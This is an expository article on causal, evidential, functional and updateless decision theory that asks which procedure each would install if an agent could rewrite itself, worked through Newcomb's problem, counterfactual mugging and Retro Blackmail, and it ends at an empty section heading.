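# Whether different decision theories would rewrite themselves into the same one

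## Causal, evidential and updateless decision theory

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose among acts when it is uncertain what each will bring about. The usual answer is that it should maximise expected utility. The agent gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, for how much it wants that outcome. For each act, it multiplies each outcome's utility by the probability of that outcome if it performs the act, adds up the results, and then chooses the act with the highest total. Most of the theorists discussed here accept this procedure but disagree about what "if it performs the act" means. The disagreement doesn't affect most everyday choices, but it matters a lot when somebody can forecast what the agent will do or when copies of the agent exist. It also raises the question of which theory an agent would adopt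 if it could use its present theory to choose the one it follows from then on.

### Two readings of "if"

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the recipe so that the disputed part stands by itself. For an act a, after observations x,

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of o, and P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability of o in the hypothetical case where the agent does a. A decision theory is then a way of interpreting the hooked arrow.

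Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act whose causal consequences are best in expectation:

CDT: choose the a that maximises E(U | do(a), x)

E stands for expected value. The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and marks an intervention: set the act to a, let everything causally downstream of the act change with it, and leave the probability of everything else where it was. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome:

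EDT: choose the a that maximises E(U | a, x)

In evidential decision theory, the agent supposes it has learned that it takes action *a* and revises all its beliefs to fit, including beliefs about things the action cannot affect.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between the two formulas with an agent that can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill. On learning that a sensible agent took the $1, one would suspect it had a good reason, perhaps a stranger nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000. If one instead changes which bill the agent takes and leaves its surroundings alone, the agent ends up $99 poorer. The two formulas can give different numbers only if the act is correlated with the rest of the world in some way other than through its effects.

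### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard case in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the agent's choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty otherwise. Its forecasts have been right 99 per cent of the time, and it can no longer change the contents of the boxes.

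Let each dollar count as one unit of utility. For the evidential reasoner, one-boxing is strong evidence of a full box and two-boxing is strong evidence of an empty one:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So it one-boxes, and it would still do so if the predictor were far less accurate. At accuracy q, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000(1 − q) + 1,000, so one-boxing is better whenever q exceeds 0.5005.

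A causal reasoner holds that its choice cannot affect the contents of the box. If it assigns probability p to the box being full, intervening on the act leaves p unchanged, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more for any p. A causal reasoner that knows itself well will expect to two-box and will expect the predictor to have foreseen this, so p is about 0.01 and two-boxing is worth $11,000. The evidential reasoner values two-boxing at the same amount. The two disagree only about one-boxing, which the causal reasoner values at $10,000 and the evidential reasoner values at $990,000.

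EDT needs the agent to be a little unsure what it will do, because it cannot condition on an event of probability zero. Some refined versions of EDT two-box. Ellery Eells's "tickle defence" and Richard Jeffrey's ratification procedure both have the agent take into account what it already knows about its inclinations or likely choice, which can remove the correlation between act and box. "EDT" below means the plain formula.

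### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives an example that needs no predictor. Two identical deterministic agents play a prisoner's dilemma once, without communicating. Each knows that the other is identical and cares only about its own payoff. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

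The causal reasoner assigns a probability p that its copy will cooperate, and holds p fixed because its own choice can't affect the copy's. Cooperating is then worth 2p, and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. It defects, the copy does the same, and each gets 1. The evidential reasoner treats its own choice as conclusive evidence of the copy's, so it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it cooperates. If the copy is imperfect and makes the same choice with probability q, cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth 3 − 2q, so the evidential reasoner cooperates if q is above three quarters.

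David Lewis argued in 1979 that this is a Newcomb problem. With these payoffs, the copy's cooperation adds 2 whatever the agent does, like the million dollars in a full opaque box, and defecting adds 1 whatever the copy does, like the $1,000 in the transparent box.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a dilemma of this kind to introduce another reading of "if". In functional decision theory (FDT), the agent chooses as if fixing the output of its decision algorithm wherever anyone runs or predicts that algorithm. Faced with its copy, it asks what would happen if this very course of reasoning ended in "cooperate". The copy goes through the same reasoning, so both would cooperate and the agent would get 2. If the reasoning ended in "defect", both would defect and it would get 1. With F for the agent's decision function and F(x) for the output of that function on observations x,

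FDT: choose the a that maximises E(U | do(F(x) = a))

FDT intervenes on the output of a mathematical function, whereas CDT intervenes on a physical act. The CDT and EDT formulas condition on the observation x, but FDT uses x only as the input that determines which output to set. When an agent plays against a copy of itself, neither player observes anything, so this second difference has no effect.

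Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation that FDT tracks "subjunctive dependence", and illustrate it with pocket calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same sum, although neither affects the other. If both also happen to be pink, their colours are merely correlated, and the second would still be pink if the first were a different colour.

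FDT and EDT disagree in the smoking lesion problem, where smoking is harmless but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and, usually, a fatal cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. A plain EDT agent abstains, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A CDT agent smokes, and so does an FDT agent, because the lesion does not run or model anyone's decision procedure.

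FDT has a gap that CDT and EDT do not. To apply it, an agent must know what else would differ if a function gave an output that it logically cannot give. Yudkowsky and Soares take a map of these dependences as an input to their formula, and call drawing one up perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) say more bluntly that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent using FDT could discover these dependences. In simple cases such as the copy, the answer is clear without a general method.

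### Counterfactual mugging

In Newcomb's problem and the copy dilemma, the agent chooses without having seen how things turned out. Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, devised a case in which the agent chooses after learning how a coin landed. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives a version with smaller sums. Omega, a perfect predictor whom the agent has every reason to believe, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega works out what the agent would have done on heads and gives it $100 if it would have paid, and nothing otherwise. The agent knows all of this. Nesov's version swaps the sides of the coin and uses $100 and $10,000. He also stipulates that the agent hears of the deal only after the toss and will never meet Omega again, so neither a prior contract nor concern for reputation can help.

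Suppose the coin has landed heads. For the causal reasoner, paying only loses $10, so paying is worth −$10 and refusing is worth $0. The evidential reasoner assigns the same values. It has already conditioned on heads, so it knows that the branch with the $100 is not real and that paying is no longer evidence of anything good. Both CDT and EDT therefore refuse to pay, although they disagree about Newcomb's problem and the copy case.

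Consider next an agent that compares whole plans. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation. In this problem only heads calls for an action, so there are just two policies to compare, "pay if the coin lands heads" and "refuse if it lands heads". A prior is the set of probabilities an agent starts from, before the observations in question; here it gives each side of the coin one half. By the prior, the policies are worth

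Pay on heads: ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45

Refuse on heads: ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = $0

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent acts as the best policy, judged from its prior, says to act:

UDT: find the policy π that maximises E(U | my policy is π), with all probabilities taken from the prior, then do π(x)

The observation x enters only at the end, to look up the action. So the updateless agent sees heads, knows that the $100 is out of reach, and hands over $10 all the same. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, first set out the idea, with Nesov's mugging as his opening example. (His original version, UDT 1.0, settles one entry of the policy at a time, and the later UDT 1.1 settles the whole policy at once.)

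Despite its name, an updateless agent responds to evidence, because a policy may prescribe different actions for different observations. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. The balls are drawn one by one, and before each draw the agent states a probability of red and receives a score for accuracy. The best policy, judged before any draw, is to state the share of red among the balls that remain, which is also what ordinary Bayesian updating gives. In the mugging, the best policy differs from what updating recommends, because what the agent does after heads determines what it receives after tails.

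Theories that judge acts after updating, such as CDT and EDT, are called "updateful". MacDermott and colleagues treat whether to update as a separate question from how to read the "if", which gives six theories. The Newcomb and copy columns below are theirs, and the last column comes from applying the same formulas to Omega's coin.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Exact copy | Mugging, after heads |
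|---|---|---|---|
| CDT (updateful) | two boxes | defect | refuse |
| EDT (updateful) | one box | cooperate | refuse |
| Updateful FDT | one box | cooperate | refuse |
| Updateless CDT | one box | defect | pay |
| Updateless EDT | one box | cooperate | pay |
| FDT (updateless) | one box | cooperate | pay |

An agent using updateless CDT, the unfamiliar row in the table, chooses a policy for its causal effects. The predictor's forecast is an effect of the agent's policy, so the agent one-boxes and pays Omega. Yet it defects against its copy, because changing the policy in one machine causes no change in the other. Being updateless is therefore not enough for cooperation with a copy. Sources disagree about where UDT itself belongs in the table. Demski and colleagues write it with conditional expectations, as updateless EDT, while MacDermott and colleagues think Dai intended something closer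 to FDT. Both readings give the same results on these three problems.

### Before the toss

The agent might instead learn of the deal before Omega tosses the coin or studies the agent, and be offered a binding contract to pay on heads. The causal reasoner recognizes that signing would cause Omega to predict payment. It values signing at $45 and not signing at nothing, because it foresees that it would refuse to pay without the contract. The evidential reasoner values the news that it has signed at the same $45. Both would sign, and would pay any fee below $45 to do so. The updateless agent does not need the contract, since it would pay Omega anyway.

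If the same causal or evidential reasoner goes without the contract and sees heads, it keeps its $10. It wants what it wanted before and has made no mistake about the odds, but learning how the coin fell has turned it against a plan it would have paid to make binding. The entry on *updateless decision theory* in the wiki of LessWrong, a web forum where much of this literature first appeared, calls this "dynamic inconsistency".

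A contract covers only one bargain that the agent foresaw, and Nesov's Omega gives no warning. An agent that can modify its own workings could go further and replace the procedure it uses to make all its later choices. Soares and Fallenstein, following the philosopher Brian Skyrms, point out that choosing the new procedure is itself a decision problem, which the agent must solve using its present theory. If a causal reasoner and an evidential reasoner could each do this, what procedure would each choose, and would it be the same one?

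## What it means to choose a successor and to be a fixed point

To ask its present theory what to run from now on, an agent needs a list of candidate procedures and a way to score them. Suppose it follows theory X, and at time t it can install any procedure in a set S. Keeping X is one of its options, so X is in S. Write V(s) for the expected utility that the agent, using X, assigns at t to installing s. Its successor is the procedure with the highest score:

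successor of X at t: the s in S that maximises V(s)

The parent is the agent that chooses a successor s, and t is the time of the modification. A causal reasoner calculates the successor's value, V(s), as E(U | do(install s)), and an evidential reasoner calculates it as E(U | install s). Both use their probabilities at t. An updateless reasoner treats the installation as one more action that a policy can prescribe, and evaluates the whole policy using its prior. Forum writers call the successor "son of CDT" or "son of EDT", but it also depends on what the parent wants, which problems it expects, when it chooses and which procedures are available.

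*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) gives an example. A CDT agent expects to face Newcomb's problem, and the predictor has not yet examined it. The agent can keep CDT or install a patched version that differs only in taking just the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. Installing the patch before the examination causes the predictor to foresee one-boxing, so the agent expects $990,000 if it installs the patch and only $11,000 if it keeps CDT.

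The patch beats CDT but need not be the successor. Yudkowsky points out that the agent might prefer some third algorithm to both. One better procedure is enough to show that a parent would give up its theory, but finding the successor requires comparing everything in S.

Several procedures may also tie for the highest score, and sometimes there is no highest score. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) discusses a case with no highest score, taken from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one, speeding up so that he finishes within two minutes. Eating a piece is worth its size to her (½, then ¼, and so on), but if she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. No single piece makes the difference between finitely many and infinitely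 many, so a causal reasoner accepts each one and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Accepting only the first 100 pieces would give her almost 1. Stopping after 101 would give her slightly more, and there is always a better stopping point. Meacham handles such cases by permitting any option close enough to the upper limit, which gives Eve many acceptable successors.

### From commitments to fixed points

Installing a procedure is a broad form of commitment. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that an agent should commit to one-boxing if it can do so before the prediction. He describes this as turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan and no longer decides anything. A successor can be such an automaton or a procedure that still weighs evidence and makes choices. Meacham's "comprehensive strategy" covers both, since it assigns an act to every decision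 problem the agent could face. A problem consists of the agent's current probabilities, its utilities and the acts available to it.

In 1982 Brian Skyrms, in a passage that Meacham quotes, called a sequence of decision problems a "world". He observed that a decision rule may recommend a conflicting rule for one world and recommend itself for another, and he called a rule "self-recommending" when it recommends itself. *The Newcomb problem* (Burgess, 2004) treated Newcomb's problem as a type of common cause problem, and Soares and Fallenstein credit Burgess with explaining why a causal reasoner would pay for the chance to commit itself in advance. In 2010 Meacham defined self-recommendation precisely, and Yudkowsky called an algorithm "reflectively inconsistent" if an agent using it wishes it had a different one. Yudkowsky added that he knew of no formal framework for comparing whole algorithms,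 only calculations for particular problems. Soares and Fallenstein then asked whether a causal reasoner would keep its own theory and which theory it would install at a given time.

A fixed point is a procedure that ranks no available replacement above itself. In the notation above, X is a fixed point if V(s) ≤ V(X) for every s in S. This is weak stability, since it allows ties. X is strictly stable if V(s) < V(X) for every s in S other than X. Pettigrew (2023) uses the weak notion in *On choosing how to choose*, where he counts a theory as self-recommending if it is among the options it permits. He argues that many rivals of expected utility theory fail even this test. The stability theorems that Demski and colleagues prove for updateless theories are also weak, since they show that the agent "does not strictly prefer" to modify itself.

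An agent that is only weakly stable may be indifferent between keeping its procedure and switching to one that ties with it. If rewriting costs a cent, it keeps its procedure, and if somebody offers it a cent to switch, it switches. Strict stability would rule this out, but taken literally it is almost impossible to achieve, because even renaming a variable in the agent's program produces a different program that scores the same. The strict notion is useful only if procedures that behave alike count as one. Even then, the agent's procedure ties with any that differs only on a problem the agent is certain it will never meet. A weakly stable agent can therefore switch to such a procedure and then behave quite differently if the problem does arise.

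An agent may want a different procedure for reasons that have nothing to do with its decision theory. In one of Meacham's examples, an agent knows a coin landed heads but will forget this before it can bet, so it would rather run a procedure that always bets on heads. Another agent cares about the happiness of sentient beings but expects to end up caring only about money, so it would rather have its later choices serve its present aims. An alcoholic who expects to give in to temptation stays away from the bar, although she would prefer a strategy of going and not drinking. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to update their beliefs in the standard Bayesian way, keep their utilities and follow their theory.

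He finds that even for these agents, neither CDT nor EDT always recommends itself. CDT fails in the case of Satan's apple. EDT fails in Allan Gibbard and William Harper's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. An agent that follows EDT sees what is in the boxes and takes both. The predictor foresees this and leaves out the million, so the agent usually gets $1,000. A procedure that takes only the first box, whatever it sees, usually gets $1,000,000, and EDT gives that procedure the higher expected utility beforehand.

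A decision theory can be a fixed point and still be a bad one. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that always picks the option that comes first in alphabetical order. If it has to choose a decision theory, it chooses "alphabetical" again, so it never changes, even though it does badly at almost everything. A causal reasoner that values its way of thinking above any sum of money is also stable, but only because its utilities rule out every change. Whether an agent would rewrite itself is a more interesting question when the agent cares about outcomes and regards its own procedure as a means to them.

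### What a rewrite leaves behind

Agents that rewrite themselves are hard to compare, because an agent's current program may be a poor guide to what it will do later. Demski and colleagues handle this with what they call the effective policy. They mark some of the actions in a policy as self-modifying and list the entries each one overwrites. They then replace each self-modifying action with one that looks the same but modifies nothing, and write the entries it would have forced directly into the policy. For example, if the action was to modify a circuit with a soldering iron, the replacement is to pretend to solder in a way no onlooker could tell from the real thing. They repeat these replacements until no self-modification remains.

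Suppose an agent learns on Monday that Omega will toss its coin on Tuesday. Its original program would refuse to pay, but the agent rewrites itself before the toss so that it will pay.

| What the agent observes | Policy as written | Effective policy |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, before the toss | rewire itself to pay on heads | go through the motions of rewiring |
| Tuesday, Omega reports heads and asks for $10 | refuse | pay |

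The effective policy produces the same outward behaviour as the original without any rewriting. The construction requires that every modification is certain to work and that what it overwrites does not depend on the policy's previous contents. Demski and colleagues also assume that the replacements eventually end and always lead to one definite policy.

An evidential reasoner that can commit itself before it sees the two transparent boxes will bind itself to take only the first. Meacham notes that, among agents with this ability, EDT becomes self-recommending again, because its followers then do as well as anyone. When it sees the boxes, the evidential reasoner that bound itself makes the same choice as an agent that was always going to take one box. But it had to override EDT to do so, whereas a fixed point in the sense used here doesn't need to override its own theory.

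The effective policy also helps to separate three things one might mean by saying that two parents end up with the same procedure:

- Same code: their successors are the same program.
- Same behaviour on every problem: their successors would choose alike in any situation, including situations that neither will ever face.
- Same behaviour on the problems still to come: their successors choose alike wherever the parents think they might have to choose.

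Two agents that run the same program with the same beliefs and utilities behave alike on every problem, including those they have yet to face. But agents can agree on every problem they have yet to face and still differ on others. If Yudkowsky's patched causal reasoner and an agent that follows FDT each have only one round of Newcomb's problem ahead, both will take one box. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, though, the patched agent would defect and the FDT agent would cooperate. Agents can also agree on every problem while running different programs. A lookup table that listed FDT's choice for every problem would behave exactly like FDT but share none of its code.

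A parent that cares only about outcomes has no reason to prefer one program over another that behaves the same way, as long as nobody rewards or punishes the program itself. It also has no reason to care what its successor would do in a problem it is sure will never arise. Its preferences can determine, at most, how the successor behaves on problems still to come, so different decision theories are most likely to share an endpoint in the sense of behaving the same way on those problems. Agreement on every problem requires a further condition, such as parents that give every problem some probability. The comparison also has to hold beliefs and utilities fixed, or the endpoints may differ for reasons unrelated to decision theory. A problem counts as still to come if the agent has yet to act, even if other parts of it have already happened, as when a predictor made its forecast last year and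 the agent chooses its boxes tomorrow.

### Fair problems

If somebody does reward or punish the program itself, any of these theories can become unstable. Yudkowsky imagines a predictor that penalizes agents running some theory Q. It inspects the agent at 7 a.m. and leaves the opaque box empty if it finds Q, but puts in $1 million if it finds anything else. The agent's choice of boxes doesn't affect what the predictor does, so every agent takes both. Agents that run Q get $1,000 and all others get $1,001,000. An agent that runs Q and can rewrite itself at 6 a.m. will therefore abandon Q, whether Q is causal, evidential or updateless. A predictor that filled the box only for agents that had replaced their procedure overnight would make all three theories unstable.

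Such a case doesn't show how well Q makes decisions, so the literature concentrates on fair problems, where payoffs depend on what an agent does or would do and not on how it reaches its decisions. Demski and colleagues give the example of an environment that punishes agents for walking east, which is fair because an agent can walk in another direction. Punishing an agent because its programmers wrote it in C++ is unfair. Their formal condition for fairness is that two policies with the same effective policy must have the same expected utility.

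Not everyone agrees that Newcomb's problem is fair. Gibbard and Harper argued in 1978 that its predictor simply rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky replies that the predictor responds only to the choice it foresees, so an agent that one-boxes by following the alphabet gets the million too. (Nozick's original predictor was less even-handed. It left the box empty if it expected the agent to decide by tossing a coin.)

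The dispute is partly about which facts about an agent may affect its payoffs. Yudkowsky calls a problem "action-determined" if the payoffs depend only on acts the agent has already performed. He argues that on these problems a causal reasoner never wishes for another algorithm. In a "decision-determined" problem, the payoffs may also depend on the sort of choice the agent makes in a decision it actually faces, whether earlier or later. This wider class includes Newcomb's problem, on which CDT is unstable. It still excludes counterfactual mugging, because after tails the payoff depends on a choice the agent never faces. The condition of Demski and colleagues concerns the agent's whole policy, so it admits counterfactual mugging too. From here on, "fair" has this widest sense.

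### Is the successor worth studying?

"Whatever a causal reasoner would install" describes a decision procedure only indirectly. To find out what an agent using it does in some problem, one must first work out which procedure a causal reasoner would install, and then how that probably less familiar procedure behaves. The description also gives no reason to favor the procedure. The arguments for CDT concern choosing acts by their effects, and they may not carry over to a successor that chooses in some other way. If there were a good independent case for the successor, one would expect it to have its own name.

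Someone who builds an agent and trusts its decision theory's decisions should also trust its decision to replace itself, which is one decision among many. If they don't trust those decisions, they have a problem whether or not the agent can modify itself. Either way, the successor needs no more separate study than anything else the agent might do.

This reply doesn't help answer whether different theories would choose the same successor. A builder may trust both a causal and an evidential reasoner to choose well by their own standards and still not know whether their choices would match. To find out, the builder has to work out what each successor would do in each problem.

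## What a causal reasoner would turn itself into

Yudkowsky's patch shows that a causal reasoner would give up CDT before a predictor examines it, but not what the reasoner would install if it could choose any procedure. Soares and Fallenstein derive an answer in a few steps from how a causal reasoner scores its options.

Suppose the reasoner chooses at time t and expects only fair problems. Procedures that prescribe the same actions then have the same value to it, so it can ignore the code and compare policies for the time from t onwards:

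V(π) = Eₜ(U | do(my policy from t on is π))

The subscript marks the probabilities that the reasoner holds at t. If π* is the policy with the highest value, the successor is any procedure that carries it out:

Son of CDT, installed at t: on observing x, do π*(x)

CDT makes a new causal supposition at every decision, holding fixed whatever the present act cannot affect. The successor keeps using the supposition its parent made at t. When it observes x, it does what the parent would have wanted it to do in that case, even if the act no longer has any good effects. It is in effect updateless CDT with the parent's beliefs at t as its prior. If at t Omega has not yet studied the agent or tossed its coin, the successor will pay on heads, because the parent values that policy at $45.

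Soares and Fallenstein explain the parent's motive using the term "optimization target", meaning an agent's preferences together with its way of working out what would happen if it acted differently. A causal reasoner's preferences may stay the same, but its target changes over time because its current action can affect less and less of the world. At time t, it can foresee that its later self will make choices it now considers bad, so it installs the successor to prevent them.

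This argument is informal. A comment on the LessWrong post *Can You Control the Past* describes the successor similarly, but with the proviso "insofar as we understand Son-of-CDT well enough to talk about its behavior". One reason for caution is that the calculation needs a causal graph with the agent's action as a single node. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an action arises from a great many transistors or neurons, and that it is not obvious how to draw such a graph.

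### Before and after the copying

In their main example, a causal reasoner can rewrite itself at t = 1, and somebody copies it at t = 2. At t = 3 the original and the copy can each rewrite themselves, and at t = 4 they play the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0.

At t = 1 the copy doesn't exist yet, and it will run whatever program the reasoner installs now. The reasoner replaces CDT with a program that cooperates, because this causes both of them to cooperate, which is worth 2, whereas keeping CDT causes both to defect, which is worth 1.

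If the reasoner missed that chance and is still using CDT at t = 3, nothing it does to its own program affects the other machine. A rewrite that settles its move is equivalent to making the move early, so the values are the same as in the dilemma, where defecting is worth 1 more however likely the other machine is to cooperate. Neither machine rewrites itself, so both defect and each gets 1.

This calculation would be correct for an outsider. Soares and Fallenstein note that a programmer who can change one of the two machines after the copying, without changing the other, should make that machine defect. At t = 3 the causal reasoner evaluates its own rewriting in the same way, as if only one machine would change. But the other machine is going through the same deliberation and will reach the same result.

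The example also depends on neither machine knowing whether it is the original. If they knew, a parent that wanted only the original's payoff would install "defect in the original, cooperate in the copy", which is worth 3 to it. The parent installs plain cooperation because that causes the best result it can get with one rule for both machines, not because it has come to believe that identical agents ought to cooperate.

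### Newcomb's problem with an early and a late scan

Suppose a causal reasoner rewrites itself at seven o'clock and expects to face Newcomb's problem later that day. A perfect predictor scans it once, at either 6:59 or 7:01, and immediately fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. Even at 6:59, the predictor can foresee both the rewriting and the eventual choice. Let p be the reasoner's probability, at seven, that an early scan has led the predictor to fill the box. The reasoner values three programs as follows.

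| Program installed at seven | If the scan is at 7:01 | If the scan was at 6:59 |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000,000p + $1,000 |
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000p |
| Take one box, unless the scan came before seven | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000p + $1,000 |

No other program does better than the third in either column, so the reasoner writes the exception into its successor.

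This can look like a mistake. The predictor at 6:59 already knew which program the reasoner would install. If the program has no exception, the predictor foresaw one-boxing and put in the million, so an agent that wants money should apparently leave the exception out. The causal reasoner can accept all of this about the predictor and still write the exception. At seven the million is either in the box or not, nothing the reasoner types can move it, and the exception is worth another $1,000 in both cases. To omit the exception because the predictor foresaw the omission, it would have to let a supposition about its rewriting change what it supposes about the earlier scan. A reasoner that did this would have one-boxed in the ordinary problem and would not have needed to rewrite itself. (An evidential reasoner, for which writing the exception would be bad news about the box, would leave it out.)

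The reasoner also knows that it will write the exception and that the predictor will have foreseen this, so its p for an early scan is close to zero. It correctly expects to leave with $1,000.

The exception is useful only if the successor can find out when the scan took place. Suppose that it never can, so that it must either always take one box or always take both. Let q be the probability, at the time of rewriting, that the scan comes after the rewriting. The two options are worth

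One-boxing: 1,000,000q + 1,000,000p(1 − q)

Two-boxing: 1,000q + (1,000,000p + 1,000)(1 − q)

The terms with p cancel, so one-boxing is worth 1,000,000q − 1,000 more than two-boxing. The successor therefore one-boxes if q exceeds 0.001. If a late scan is right only with probability a, the threshold becomes 0.001/(2a − 1). This is about 0.00102 when a is 0.99 and 0.002 when a is 0.75.

With these sums, the successor behaves differently from an unconditional one-boxer only when it is almost certain that the scan came first. If it has even a one per cent doubt, it takes only one box and gives up the $1,000.

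### Causal descent rather than the clock

Soares and Fallenstein describe the successor as doing well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after t and badly in those that began before. The dates are a convenient shorthand, but the calculation depends on whether the rewriting can affect the forecast. *Son of CDT*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, comes closer to this. It says that an updateless agent acts as if it controlled everything logically correlated with its choice, while the successor acts as if it controlled only the correlated things causally downstream of its own creation. The successor therefore one-boxes if Omega examines it, but two-boxes if Omega examined the parent and worked out from it what the successor would do.

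A prediction can be made after an agent rewrites itself and still be unaffected by the rewriting. Suppose a predictor copies the agent's program at 6:59, and the agent rewrites itself at seven. At noon the next day, the predictor runs the copy forward, through the rewriting and on to the choice of boxes, and fills the boxes accordingly. Nothing the agent installed at seven could have changed the copy, so the successor two-boxes. If the predictor had examined the successor itself at noon, the successor would have one-boxed. The predictor may be equally accurate in both cases.

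The rewriting might even prompt the forecast. Suppose a predictor hears that the agent has rewritten itself, and this leads it to make a forecast from an old backup of the parent. The forecast is in one sense downstream of the rewriting, because it would not have been made otherwise. But it would have been the same whatever the agent had installed, and only differences between policies matter when the parent compares them. By the derivation above, the successor two-boxes here too. Arbital's "causally downstream" therefore has to mean that the forecast would vary with what the parent installs.

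Suppose the agent has an exact copy several light years away, and the two must play a prisoner's dilemma before any signal can pass between them. Whether the successor cooperates depends on when the copy was made, not on how far away it is. If the copy was made after the rewriting, it runs the program that the parent installed, and the successor cooperates with it. If the copy was made before the rewriting, it may well have rewritten itself in the same way, but the parent's rewriting didn't cause that, so the successor defects. The same goes for two agents that engineers on different planets happened to write identically, as long as neither agent can examine the other before choosing.

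Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe a predictor that bases its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth. A commitment to one-box made at any point in the agent's life comes too late to affect the forecast, so a causal reasoner would still plan to take both boxes. It would plan to one-box only if it could choose before its birth and intervene on its own genes.

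The dividing line also stays in place if the successor later rewrites itself or builds another agent. Arbital notes that all further agents in the line will care whether Omega's knowledge of them is downstream of the moment when the CDT agent first wrote code. This is because the successor judges every later act, including a further rewrite, by the supposition made at t, and π* is already the best policy by that standard. As long as the problems it meets are fair, the successor has no reason to prefer another procedure, so it is a fixed point in the weak sense. A causal reasoner thus reaches a stable procedure in one step, and that procedure permanently ignores correlations that the first rewrite could not affect.

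### Retro Blackmail

This defect might be small if problems that originate in the agent's past were rare, but Soares and Fallenstein argue that anyone with the agent's original source code can create one.

They begin with an ordinary case of blackmail. An artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher known for honesty obtains its source code and can use it to predict the agent perfectly. The researcher has also written a virus that would crash the market and cost the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and the agent can stop it only by sending the researcher $100 million in that time. The researcher is very risk-averse and will release the virus only if quite sure the agent will pay.

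Once the virus is out, a causal reasoner pays, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. But if the agent can rewrite itself before the researcher obtains its code, CDT recommends installing a program that refuses to pay. The researcher then reads the new program, foresees the refusal and does not release the virus, so the agent loses nothing.

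In the Retro Blackmail problem, the researcher works from the agent's *original* source code. The agent can rewrite itself after the researcher gets this code and before the researcher decides about the virus. Both know this, so the researcher has to predict whether the agent will rewrite itself as well as whether it will pay. The researcher does this by working out what an instance of the agent, started from the original code, would do if offered a rewrite that makes it refuse to pay ("the patch").

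Let r be the agent's probability that this instance accepts the patch. If it does, the researcher never releases the virus and the agent loses nothing, patched or not. If it doesn't, the researcher releases the virus, and a patched agent loses $150 million while an unpatched one pays $100 million:

Accept the patch: −$150 million × (1 − r)

Decline the patch: −$100 million × (1 − r)

The agent's own decision has no causal effect on the instance, so r is the same in both lines, and declining is better by $50 million × (1 − r). The agent therefore declines unless it is certain that the instance accepts. The instance reasons the same way and declines too, the researcher releases the virus, and the agent pays. The problem is fair, since any agent that would end up refusing escapes, whether its programmers wrote it to refuse or it would have rewritten itself to do so.

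The same formula explains why a causal reasoner might pay $49 million to *avoid* the patch, as Soares and Fallenstein remark in a footnote. If the agent is sure that the instance declined, then r is 0 and the patch would raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million. It would then pay any price below $50 million to stay unpatched, although paying $49 million would bring its total loss to $149 million. If it thinks the instance equally likely to accept or decline, the most it would pay is $25 million. Soares and Fallenstein note that the agent can consistently be certain that the instance declines, depending on how one draws the causal graph.

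Rewriting itself earlier would not help the agent. Even if it did so as soon as it started running, before the researcher took any interest in it, its original source code would already exist, and nothing it did later could cause that code to have been different. Every successor that CDT would install, at any time, therefore gives in to this threat. Choosing whole policies doesn't fix this either. Soares and Fallenstein observe that an updateless version of CDT refuses to pay in the ordinary blackmail case but still pays in the retro version. To resist, an agent must assume, as an FDT agent would, that the instance will reach the same conclusion it does. It then compares both accepting the patch, in which case nobody releases the virus, with both declining, in which case it loses $100 million. A causal reasoner would not install a procedure that reasons this way about its own past, so developers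 can't rely on it to make this repair itself.

The threat works only if the opponent relies on the old code and nothing else. Let h be the agent's probability that the researcher will check its present program instead. The patch saves the agent $100 million if the researcher does so, and costs it at most $50 million otherwise. A causal reasoner will therefore accept the patch if h is above one third. This is the same kind of calculation as for the unknown scan time, but the threshold is far higher because the sums at stake are closer together.

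### An agent that may be the simulation

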